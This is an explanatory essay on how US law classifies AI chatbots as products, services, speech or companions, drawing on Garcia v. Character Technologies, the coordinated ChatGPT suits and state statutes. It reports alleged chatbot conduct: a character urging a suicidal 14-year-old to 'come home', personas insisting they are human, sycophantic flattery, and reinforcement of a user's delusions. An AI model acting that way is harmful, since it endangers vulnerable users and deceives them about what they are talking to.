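# Tool or companion: how legal categories for AI chatbots decide which safety rules apply

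## How a legal category decides which safety duties apply

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses by generating replies to what its user types or says. Depending on the statute or lawsuit, the same chatbot may count as a product, a service, a form of speech, a companion, something like a professional, or an agent acting for somebody, and the safety duties differ by category.

The question became pressing when American families began suing chatbot companies over deaths. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025. In January 2026, Google and the role-play company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits over teenagers' suicides, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, by the count in *AI Chatbots*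 (2026), a report from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science.

### One model behind two kinds of chatbot

Modern chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), developers then train the model further on human judgements of its answers, so that it favours the replies people prefer. This training doesn't tie the model to one purpose, so a company can use the same model as a tutor or a virtual boyfriend, mostly by changing the product built around it.

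The simplest change is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. One prompt might tell the model to explain algebra step by step and keep to schoolwork. Another might tell it to play a sardonic forty-year-old ship's captain who is secretly fond of the user. Software around the model can also store facts from earlier conversations and feed them back in, so that a reply on Thursday takes account of an exam or a quarrel with a parent on Tuesday. A persona (a consistent name and manner, often with a face and a voice) gives the user someone to come back to. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) write that the makers of apps such as Replika and Character.AI retrain a language model, write system prompts for it, and add memory of personal details and expressions of affection.

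Companion chatbots simulate a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user, though statutes define the term differently. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot that its maker offers for many tasks. The two kinds share some features. Assistants can also recall earlier conversations, and JCOTS reports that developers across the industry now train a "persona" or "character" into their models to make them more appealing.

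In an invented example, Dana is 16 and uses a general-purpose assistant for her chemistry homework. During the autumn she starts telling it about her parents' separation, and by December she talks to it every night before bed. The model and its instructions have not changed since September, and only the stored memories are different. Her friend Luis, also 16, spends his evenings on a role-play app that runs on a similar model, talking to a character who uses a pet name for him and asks where he has been. One night, both type the same sentence, saying they would rather not be alive. Each chatbot replies with a few sympathetic lines and continues the conversation without mentioning a crisis service.

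Dana's half of the story is plausible. JCOTS cites a six-month qualitative study whose participants often experienced "relational drift", in which exchanges about tasks became more intimate.

### Definition, duty, enforcement, remedy

What the law can do about that night depends on four steps. The chatbot, or the company behind it, must first meet a legal definition. If it does, a duty applies. Somebody must then have the power to enforce that duty. If they succeed, a remedy follows, such as money for the injured person, a fine, or an order to change the chatbot. If any step fails, the user gets nothing from that law, however bad the harm, although another law may still help.

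California's companion chatbot statute, SB 243, has all four steps. It applies to "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Operators must keep a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referral to crisis services. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors and, from July 2027, report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation may sue, and the court awards any remedy.

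If Luis lives in California, SB 243 very clearly covers his app. Dana's assistant gave the same reply to the same sentence, but whether SB 243 required its maker to give her a crisis referral depends entirely on how the law defines a companion chatbot. Some definitions exclude general-purpose assistants and tutoring tools, but *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's survey of the year's chatbot bills, notes that a definition based on conversational capability may cover them even when companionship is not their main function.

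A legal definition can describe the organizations a rule binds instead of the chatbot. The federal health privacy rule, issued under a 1996 statute known as HIPAA, binds health plans, most health care providers, certain clearing houses and the businesses that work for them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the Congressional Research Service concluded that the rule likely covers AI tools that plans and providers use on patients' information, and likely misses many consumer apps. So the rule would probably protect what Dana wrote about her low mood to a chatbot run by her doctor's practice, but probably not the same words in her homework assistant.

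Enforcement is the other point where these protections tend to weaken. Most of the bills the Future of Privacy Forum examined give enforcement power to state attorneys general, and only some also let individuals sue. Where only the attorney general can act, a family with a strong complaint depends on a busy public office to take it up.

### The basic concepts of liability

Many of the American lawsuits rest on law much older than any chatbot statute. The most familiar part of that law is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, divides negligence into three questions: whether the defendant owed a duty of care to a foreseeable plaintiff, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach caused damage. Negligence can apply to both products and services, but the standard of care for services often comes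 from a profession such as medicine or law. A homework assistant belongs to no profession, so a court would have to take the standard from something else, perhaps the company's own safety policies or its competitors' practices.

Under strict product liability, the court asks whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury, so even a careful maker can lose. The rationale, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the manufacturer should bear the costs of injuries resulting from its product. Liability is still not automatic. People can be harmed by products that work exactly as they should, as the legal textbook on Open Casebook points out, and a plaintiff must always prove causation and damage. OpenAI disputed causation in the case of Adam Raine, the California 16-year-old. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and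 had not caused his death, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

A manufacturing defect is a flaw in how one particular item was made, but the chatbot suits mostly concern the other two kinds, design defects and inadequate warnings. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. One common test, as described in VCU Pressbooks' *Product Liability*, is whether the risk of harm outweighs the product's usefulness for its intended purpose, despite any warnings. (Strict liability is similar to negligence here, since weighing a design's risks against its uses is close to asking whether a careful maker would have chosen it.) In the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, twelve suits that the Superior Court of California coordinated in February 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers point to features such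 as persistent memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery of the user's feelings and round-the-clock availability.

Failure to warn means not telling users about a risk that the maker knew of or should have known of. VCU Pressbooks gives the example of a ladder that collapses because its owner set it at a poor angle to the wall. The manufacturer should have warned about this mistake because it was foreseeable. Dana's use of a homework assistant for comfort at midnight looks similar, since the company did not offer the assistant for that purpose but could have foreseen that use.

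A deceptive practice is a misleading statement or omission likely to affect consumers' decisions. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans such practices nationally. Every state also has its own statute, which the attorney general enforces and under which consumers can often sue. Under these laws, the company's words matter more than its chatbot's design. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2025) noted that some chatbots' public marketing promotes mental health benefits while their terms rule out that use. A regulator can challenge such a mismatch without first deciding whether the chatbot is a product or a service.

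Lawyers can plead more than one theory. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence, and adds a claim under California's unfair competition law, all on the same facts.

Courts have ruled on these theories mostly on motions to dismiss, which California calls demurrers. The defendant asks the judge to end the case early, and the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy on those facts. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. That ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective or that it caused a death, and it does not bind other courts. When a claim survives the motion, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and testimony, and the company has a new reason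 to settle. Settlements leave the facts undecided. As of August 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the suits over health-related AI, including Garcia, as generally in their early phases and without findings on the merits.

### Six categories side by side

In US law the categories line up roughly as follows, with many local exceptions.

| Category | Main duty | Usual defence | Usual enforcer |
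|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Sell no defective design; warn of foreseeable risks | It is a service or speech; it did not cause the harm | Injured users and families |
| Service | Take reasonable care | The company acted reasonably; nobody could have foreseen the harm | Injured users and families |
| Speech | None of its own; the label limits other duties | The First Amendment; Section 230 | None; the company raises it in court |
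| Companion | Disclose that it is AI; respond to talk of suicide | The chatbot falls outside the definition or within an exemption | Attorneys general; in some states, injured users |
| Professional | Do not practise, or claim to practise, without a licence | It gives general information, not treatment or advice | Licensing boards; attorneys general |
| Agent | The person or firm behind it answers for its acts | Someone else directed the act | The injured party; prosecutors |

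Unlike the other categories, speech protects a company from duties that those categories would impose. That protection could come from the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, or from Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*.

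The word "agent" causes trouble because engineers use it for software that takes actions by itself, such as booking a flight, while lawyers use it for a person who acts on another's behalf. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced this problem in August 2026. It held that under the federal hacking law, a person "accesses" a computer, not the AI tool. Techdirt observed that the hard part is working out which person.

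A chatbot can fall into several categories at once. Luis's app could be a defective product and also a companion under a state statute. If the character also claimed to be a therapist, the licensing rules might apply too.

### Who argues for which label

Each side argues for the label whose legal consequences it wants. In the coordinated California litigation, the plaintiffs call ChatGPT a product, and the court's title for the proceedings includes the word. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, as the National Law Review reported in *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Another National Law Review article predicts that the service label will decide the case if a court accepts it. That seems right for the strict liability claims but too strong for the rest, because service providers can also be liable for negligence.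 In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, while courts were still divided over whether such features are products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Companies label their chatbots differently in different settings. Character.AI argued in Garcia both that its chatbot was a service and that its output was speech. OpenAI argued in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also seems to have invoked the First Amendment in that case, judging by the reply in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Outside court, OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they did not design their assistants for emotional support or connection,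 while acknowledging that people use them that way. Microsoft's head of AI, however, spoke more openly in a 2024 interview cited by JCOTS of a "companion" that would encourage and support its user.

The critics also classify chatbots inconsistently. One family's complaint, which the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarised, accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed therapist and also of selling a defective product. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, favours regulation but compares chatbots to "interactive services", even though OpenAI itself prefers "service" to "product". Thayer is arguing against the free-speech defence, and the "service" label is useful for that argument.

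Lawyers are allowed to plead alternatives, and each side has reasons that go beyond tactics. Courts long kept software out of product liability because its failures looked more like bad service than like a faulty car, or because they did not want to impose strict liability for spreading ideas. Critics can answer that a company which designs a chatbot, sells it to millions and controls its features is in the same position as a manufacturer. Congress could also settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*.

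## Product or service: when strict liability applies to a chatbot

A strict liability claim against a chatbot company depends on whether the court calls the chatbot a product, because American law attaches strict liability to products. Most other claims that families bring against these companies don't depend on that classification. The reasons for tying strict liability to products go back to factory goods. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in a separate opinion that she should not have to prove the bottler was careless. Traynor made the principle law in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a power tool.

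As SCOCAblog explains, Traynor was responding to mass production, which had left buyers unable to judge a product's soundness or complain to a local maker. A warranty claim required a contract with the manufacturer, which a shop's customer usually lacked. A negligence claim required the customer to identify the careless act in a long production process. The manufacturer, meanwhile, could anticipate the hazard and insure against it. Services seemed different because a plumber or a surgeon deals directly with the customer and shapes the work to that person's needs. If the work goes wrong, the customer knows whom to blame and has a fair chance of showing why.

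The usual definition of a product comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 19, a product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count when the context of their distribution and use is similar enough to that of tangible goods. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, and Florida's courts follow an older one, which gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the term.

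### Ideas in books, and software that does things

Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products, even when the object containing them is one. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product, although the physical volume might be. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It also suggested in passing that software might be a product when it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A chatbot can resemble either the encyclopedia or a chart, depending on whether it is explaining something or someone is relying on it to complete a task.

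Judges have applied the same rule to entertainment. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in Garcia reviews several cases in which courts refused to impose strict liability for Dungeons & Dragons literature, for a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, and for games, films and internet material that families blamed for a young man's killings.

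Courts have disagreed about whether software that performs a function is a product. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product in a suit by someone whom a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver, which had nothing to do with any idea the app expressed. Courts applying California law have split over the Uber app. Two state courts found that it mainly provides a transport service, while a federal court called it a product.

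### The argument premise by premise

The case for calling a chatbot a product rests on four premises:

1. An intangible thing can be a product if a company distributes it, and people use it, much as they would ordinary goods.
2. The company distributes the chatbot to a mass market with a uniform design.
3. The company controls the chatbot's risks, and the user doesn't.
4. The injury comes from that design, and not merely from ideas in the chatbot's replies.

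Some courts have rejected the argument at the start because an app is intangible, which is a poor reason by itself. Electricity is intangible too, and the Restatement's drafters allowed it to count as a product. Tangibility also has little to do with Traynor's reasons for strict liability, which concerned who could foresee an injury and who could pay for it.

The objection to calling a chatbot's design uniform is that every conversation is different. A companion app gives each user a different character, and stored memories change how an assistant replies to that user over time. SCOCAblog, writing about social media, answers that a hammer is a product whether the buyer builds a house or hangs a picture with it, and that the software behind a personalised feed is the same for everyone. This argument holds for a chatbot's features but not for its replies. Dana's homework assistant and a stranger's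 have the same memory function, but after six months they will answer the same sentence differently. A plaintiff therefore has to argue that a feature is defective, rather than a particular reply.

SCOCAblog also argues that platform companies have no direct relationship with their users. That is too strong for chatbots, since anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms of use. Still, millions of people accept the same terms without negotiating them, and knowing the company's name doesn't help a user find a careless decision in its training process.

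The company's continuing control over a chatbot makes it harder to classify as a product. Courts traditionally judge a product by its condition when it left the maker's control, but a chatbot never does. The company can replace the model overnight, which makes the chatbot look more like a continuing service. A plaintiff can reply that a company with that much control has even less excuse for leaving a known danger in place. In practice, though, someone still has to establish which version the user was talking to and what that version was like.

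The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) anticipates another argument developers can make about control. In many design cases the plaintiff must identify a feasible alternative design, but no identifiable piece of programming produced the harmful sentence, and often nobody understands exactly why the model generated it. This argument seems to me insufficient for the developers' defense.

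A carmaker can be liable for weak brakes even if no one traces a crash to a specific detail of their design. A company can likewise compare two versions of a chatbot over thousands of test conversations and see which one more often encourages suicidal users to end their lives.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend because a companion chatbot injures people almost entirely through words, and the mushroom case suggests that words are not a product.

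### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The following account comes from his mother's complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. The app was then rated for children 12 and over. Sewell talked to a character presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one named Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were romantic and sexual.

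Within a couple of months he was dependent on the app. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit the basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would think if he could come home to her right now. The reply urged him to, and moments later he took his own life.

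His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed a language model, LaMDA, as engineers at Google, which refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. They left to start Character Technologies, which later used Google's cloud computers. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which also rehired both founders.

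The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was a service and that the First Amendment barred every claim. In May 2025 she let nearly all of the case proceed and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

In deciding whether the app was a product, Conway separated Garcia's complaints about its content from those about its design. Garcia objected to what the characters had told her son, including the sexual exchanges and the remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She linked the content to the design by reasoning that the harmful conversations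 "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Conway's holding, which was about the app, is narrower than some of the commentary. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, described the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. In *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) kept Conway's condition, writing that the app is a product so long as the defect arises from its design.

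The lawyers' reading has some support in Conway's ruling on Google. A company that supplies a component can be liable if it substantially helps build that component into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied the specialised computing it needed, and that the defect was the model's human-like character. Conway let that theory proceed. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped, because its own researchers had studied the dangers of such models.

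Several other claims went forward, and most would have even if the app were a service. Conway allowed the negligence claim under a broad Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take precautions. She rejected the argument that the company had a special duty because it controlled the app, since Florida courts reserve that duty for cases such as a hospital with a patient in its custody. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Claims for deceptive practices, unjust enrichment and violation of a Florida child-protection statute also survived.

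Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the company's conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who wasn't present.

### Which defects belong to the design

The order gives no test for separating design from ideas. One workable test is whether the company could fix the alleged defect without deciding which ideas the chatbot may express.

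A missing age check easily qualifies as a complaint about the product's design, because the company could add one without changing a word of any conversation. Conway listed it as a design complaint, and a judge in an earlier Florida case had recommended treating the dating app Grindr's lack of age detection the same way. It is harder to prove that the missing check caused the injury. Character.AI's rating allowed 12-year-olds, so an accurate check would have let Sewell in unless the company had also raised the minimum age.

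A persona that claims to be human is harder to classify. Garcia alleged that characters stuttered and displayed the moving dots of someone typing, and that many insisted they were real people when users asked. The dots are part of the interface. The claim to be a real person is made in words, but it is a false statement about the product itself, and the company could train the model never to make it, whatever the topic, so it is closer to a misleading label than to an idea in a book. Conway also let the same allegation proceed as a deceptive practice, so a plaintiff could still pursue it if the court found that the chatbot was not a product.

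Memory is an ordinary design feature, since engineers decide what the system stores and when it retrieves it. Garcia (2025) complained in her Senate testimony of memory that captures a psychiatric profile of children. A company could limit memory without restricting any opinion. But stored facts seldom hurt anyone until they shape a reply, so a defect in memory usually still causes injury through the chatbot's words.

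Judges could reasonably disagree most about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. A defendant can argue that agreement is an opinion, and that penalising it means penalising a point of view. But the tendency comes from training and appears whatever the user believes. OpenAI treated it as a fault in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days for making ChatGPT too flattering. A company that can withdraw a version for this reason will have trouble arguing that the behaviour is not part of the chatbot's design.

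If a plaintiff sues over a particular sentence alone, such as the Daenerys character's last reply to Sewell, the exception for ideas applies and strict liability does not. But lawyers can nearly always redescribe such a claim as one about design. When Dana writes that she would rather not be alive and her assistant replies with sympathy but no crisis line, her parents could sue over the reply or over the lack of any system for detecting such messages. The second claim describes a real design choice, because companies do build such systems. But if every harmful sentence counts as a failure to block that sentence, the exception for ideas protects nothing, and Conway's remark about what the design defects made possible could be read that way. A court could preserve the exception by requiring the plaintiff to identify a feature that operates across many conversations and an alternative that would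 have made those conversations safer overall.

### No appeal, then a settlement and a bankruptcy

No appeal court examined this reasoning. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The free-speech group FIRE asked Conway to allow one, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about new technologies influence the law that follows. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google settled in January 2026, before trial.

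The order is therefore one federal trial judge's view of how Florida law applies to a chatbot. Other judges, even in the same courthouse, can follow it but don't have to. A decision from the federal appeals court above Conway would have bound federal trial judges in its region when they applied Florida law, but only the Florida Supreme Court could have settled the point for the state. An appeal would also have tested the distinction between design and ideas. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, but also that such suits might overrun the AI industry.

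On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it cited high costs coupled with potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million and emphasised development costs. The lawsuits contributed, but these accounts don't show that they would have bankrupted the company by themselves.

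*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two buyers. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, including its brand and AI models, and plans to keep it running without the accounts of users under 18. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain of Character.ai's legal claims. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, 2026.

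Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with older claims will generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company's remaining money rather than from the app's new owner. The bankruptcy exposes a weakness in Traynor's argument, because he assumed that a manufacturer could insure itself and absorb the cost. It also makes Conway's ruling on Google more useful to future plaintiffs, because a component supplier may still be solvent when the company that sold the chatbot is not.

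### The ChatGPT cases

The next big test of product status is a California case about a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT. According to his parents' complaint, Adam Raine began using it for schoolwork in 2024, came to confide in it about suicide, and died in April 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said he had misused it in breach of its terms of use. Misuse is a recognised defence in product cases, but it is much weaker when the maker could have foreseen it.

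The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers twelve suits, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The original petition covered eight of the suits, all claiming strict liability, negligence and unfair business practices. Five of the eight concern deaths, and the other three concern people who say ChatGPT caused delusions or other psychological harm. Four of the suits add a claim based on California's crime of assisting suicide.

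All eight cases concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025, so changing versions are less of a problem. But only two of the eight users were minors. The lack of an age check was the easiest defect to classify in Garcia, but an age check would not have helped the six adults. Their cases depend on GPT-4o's memory, human-like mannerisms and flattery, where design is much harder to separate from expression.

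The February 2026 order paused challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. It didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service, and no ruling on that question appears to have followed by December 2026.

One of the twelve suits arose from the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. A federal court ruled in a related case in April 2026, but the ruling concerned parallel proceedings in state and federal court and did not decide whether a chatbot is a product.

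### What the Meta verdict adds

The defendants in the ChatGPT cases can cite *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the California case in which a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. The jury never considered the plaintiffs' four product liability claims because, SCOCAblog reports, the court had already rejected them, holding that social media platforms are services because they are not tangible. The court added that the usual tests for a design defect don't work when everyone uses the platform differently, and that negligence is flexible enough to deal with new technology.

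Other judges have disagreed. In *Neville v. Snap*, where families blamed Snapchat's design for connecting teenagers with fentanyl dealers, a California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims. The federal judge handling the national social media litigation declined to call the platforms products as a whole, but held that particular functions could be products if they were distributed and used enough like tangible goods. Conway cited that decision, and her own distinction between design and ideas resembles it.

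The judge in the ChatGPT cases is free to follow any of these trial courts. The feature-by-feature approach fits chatbots best because it lets a court assess the age gate, the memory store and the language model separately. But it is harder to apply to chatbots than to social media. Other users write most of the harmful material on social media, so a court can set their posts aside and examine the features that deliver them. The company's own model writes a chatbot's replies, which makes the company look more responsible for the harm but leaves the court far fewer features to examine separately from the words.

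The verdict also shows how much a plaintiff can win without having the chatbot classified as a product. Strict liability would mainly help a family that can prove a chatbot was dangerous but can't prove that anyone at the company was careless, for instance because the company had tested the chatbot thoroughly by the standards of the time. It can also apply to sellers further along the supply chain.

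### Settling the question by statute

Legislators could settle whether a chatbot is a product without waiting for an appeal. The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive to expressly cover software. In the United States, a federal bill called the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so OpenAI could no longer defeat a claim by calling ChatGPT a service. A strict liability bill in New Jersey would change the law only in that state. Product liability is mostly state law, so state legislatures can change it without Congress's permission, but companies would face different rules in different states until Congress acted.

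A statute that classifies chatbots as products would not establish that flattery is a defect, and it could not override the First Amendment if a court decided that a chatbot's replies are protected speech. Dana's parents would not have to argue that a homework assistant is a product, but they would still have to prove that the missing crisis referral was a defect and that it contributed to whatever happened to her.

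## Product or speech: free-speech and platform-immunity defences

Calling a chatbot a product may not help an injured family much if the First Amendment protects the chatbot's replies as speech. The amendment limits what the government can do, including when a court orders a company to pay damages for words, so a speech defence can defeat a lawsuit even when the family could prove negligence or a defect. It can also defeat a statute, because a law about what a chatbot must or must not tell users would have to pass the tests courts apply to censorship and compelled speech.

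### How the defence works

Character Technologies made this argument in Garcia, in the first motion to dismiss that any defendant filed in the chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In outline it runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects books, films and games. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. It reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world.
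2. A chatbot character does much the same in text.
3. Users have a right to receive speech, whoever produced it.
4. Damages, or an order to change the chatbot, would restrict what users can receive.
5. The claim therefore fails unless the words fall into an unprotected category, such as incitement or obscenity, or the restriction passes strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a rule no broader than necessary.

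The company relied on decades of cases in which courts refused to hold artists and broadcasters liable for what audiences did. The Daily Journal reported that its lawyer cited suits over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". FIRE adds a 1979 Florida case in which a court refused to hold television networks liable for a boy's alleged addiction to violent programmes and the violence he then committed. The courts in these cases worried that a duty to protect the most vulnerable listener would leave everyone else with only bland material.

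In *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, written three months before the court ruled, Calvert (2025) found a "mountain" of precedent supporting the motion. He also saw a tactical advantage in the third step, because a judge who focuses on the listener can avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its makers are speaking. Goldman thought this tactic also had drawbacks. The company gave up some of its strongest arguments by saying so little about who publishes the replies, and it had to defend a right to receive speech on behalf of a listener who had died and had allegedly been addicted to that speech.

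### What the Garcia court held

Judge Conway accepted part of the argument in an order that Garcia (2025) gave to the Senate as an exhibit in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. A litigant usually can't assert someone else's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers asserting their customers' rights. Conway compared Character Technologies to a beer vendor who had challenged Oklahoma's ban on selling weak beer to young men. Garcia's suit would restrict what the company offers its users, so the company could assert their rights.

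It still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway found that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had likened a chatbot to a video game but, in her view, needed to explain how the two were similar.

Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners decide to exclude a certain message and write an algorithm to remove it, the algorithm carries out their choice. She asked whether any human makes an expressive choice if the owners instead ask a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and let the model work out what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second case "at this stage", and said she was not prepared to hold that it was speech.

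She didn't hold that it was *not* speech, either. She cited another judge's reluctance to dismiss claims early when other courts disagree and no higher court has given a binding answer. Goldman expected the defence to try again at summary judgment, the later stage when a judge looks at the evidence, but the case settled first.

Several accounts went further than the order. Courthouse News reported Conway as saying that large language models "are not speech". The title of a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), refers to the chatbot's rights, but the company had asserted only its users' rights. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project took the ruling to mean that the outputs aren't protected because they lack human intention, a rule Conway never adopted. She agreed with the defendants that Garcia's intent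 requirement came from cases about expressive conduct, such as flag burning, though she added that speech must be expressive too. The Free Speech Center was more accurate, reporting that she had rejected "some" of the free-speech claims.

### Does somebody have to mean the words?

TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a friend-of-the-court brief opposing free-speech protection for text generated by language models. It argued that a model generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data, so no human intends the result and it has no expressive purpose.

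FIRE answers that people are involved throughout. Developers select the training material, reward some replies over others and adjust the model until it behaves as they want. FIRE compares them to the organisers of a parade, whose choice of marchers the Supreme Court has treated as expression. Users also contribute by asking for a story or a recipe. FIRE also cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that Roblox had addicted its players. The judge reasoned that humans had developed the algorithms and intended the resulting words and images.

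That reasoning fits a scripted game better than a chatbot. Writers script a game character's lines, but nobody at Character Technologies wrote or approved the Daenerys character's last message to Sewell Setzer. Still, the company presumably wanted a character that would stay in role and sound affectionate. Barrett left open whether such a general intention is enough.

FIRE's better argument is that if chatbot output were never speech, officials could forbid chatbots to criticise them, or require every chatbot to leave the Tuskegee Airmen, America's first Black military pilots, out of a pupil's history project. It would also make no sense to sue for defamation over a chatbot's false statements, as people have done, because only speech can defame. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy & Technology, joined FIRE in asking for an immediate appeal.

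These examples make it hard to defend a rule that chatbot output is never speech. The best answer to FIRE and Calvert is to accept that it often is, but argue that the First Amendment still allows some liability for it. Unlike a ban on criticising officials, a duty not to encourage a suicidal 14-year-old to die suppresses no viewpoint in politics or history, and users could still read about suicide and discuss it.

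The older media cases also involved a different kind of communication. Osbourne recorded one song for everybody without knowing who was listening. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, sometimes minutes after that person has described a plan to die, which makes the exchange more like a private conversation. Courts have occasionally allowed people to be punished for what they said in private conversations, but the law is unsettled even when both speakers are human. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. But in 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, while upholding a ban on assisting it.

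### Unprotected speech and claims about design

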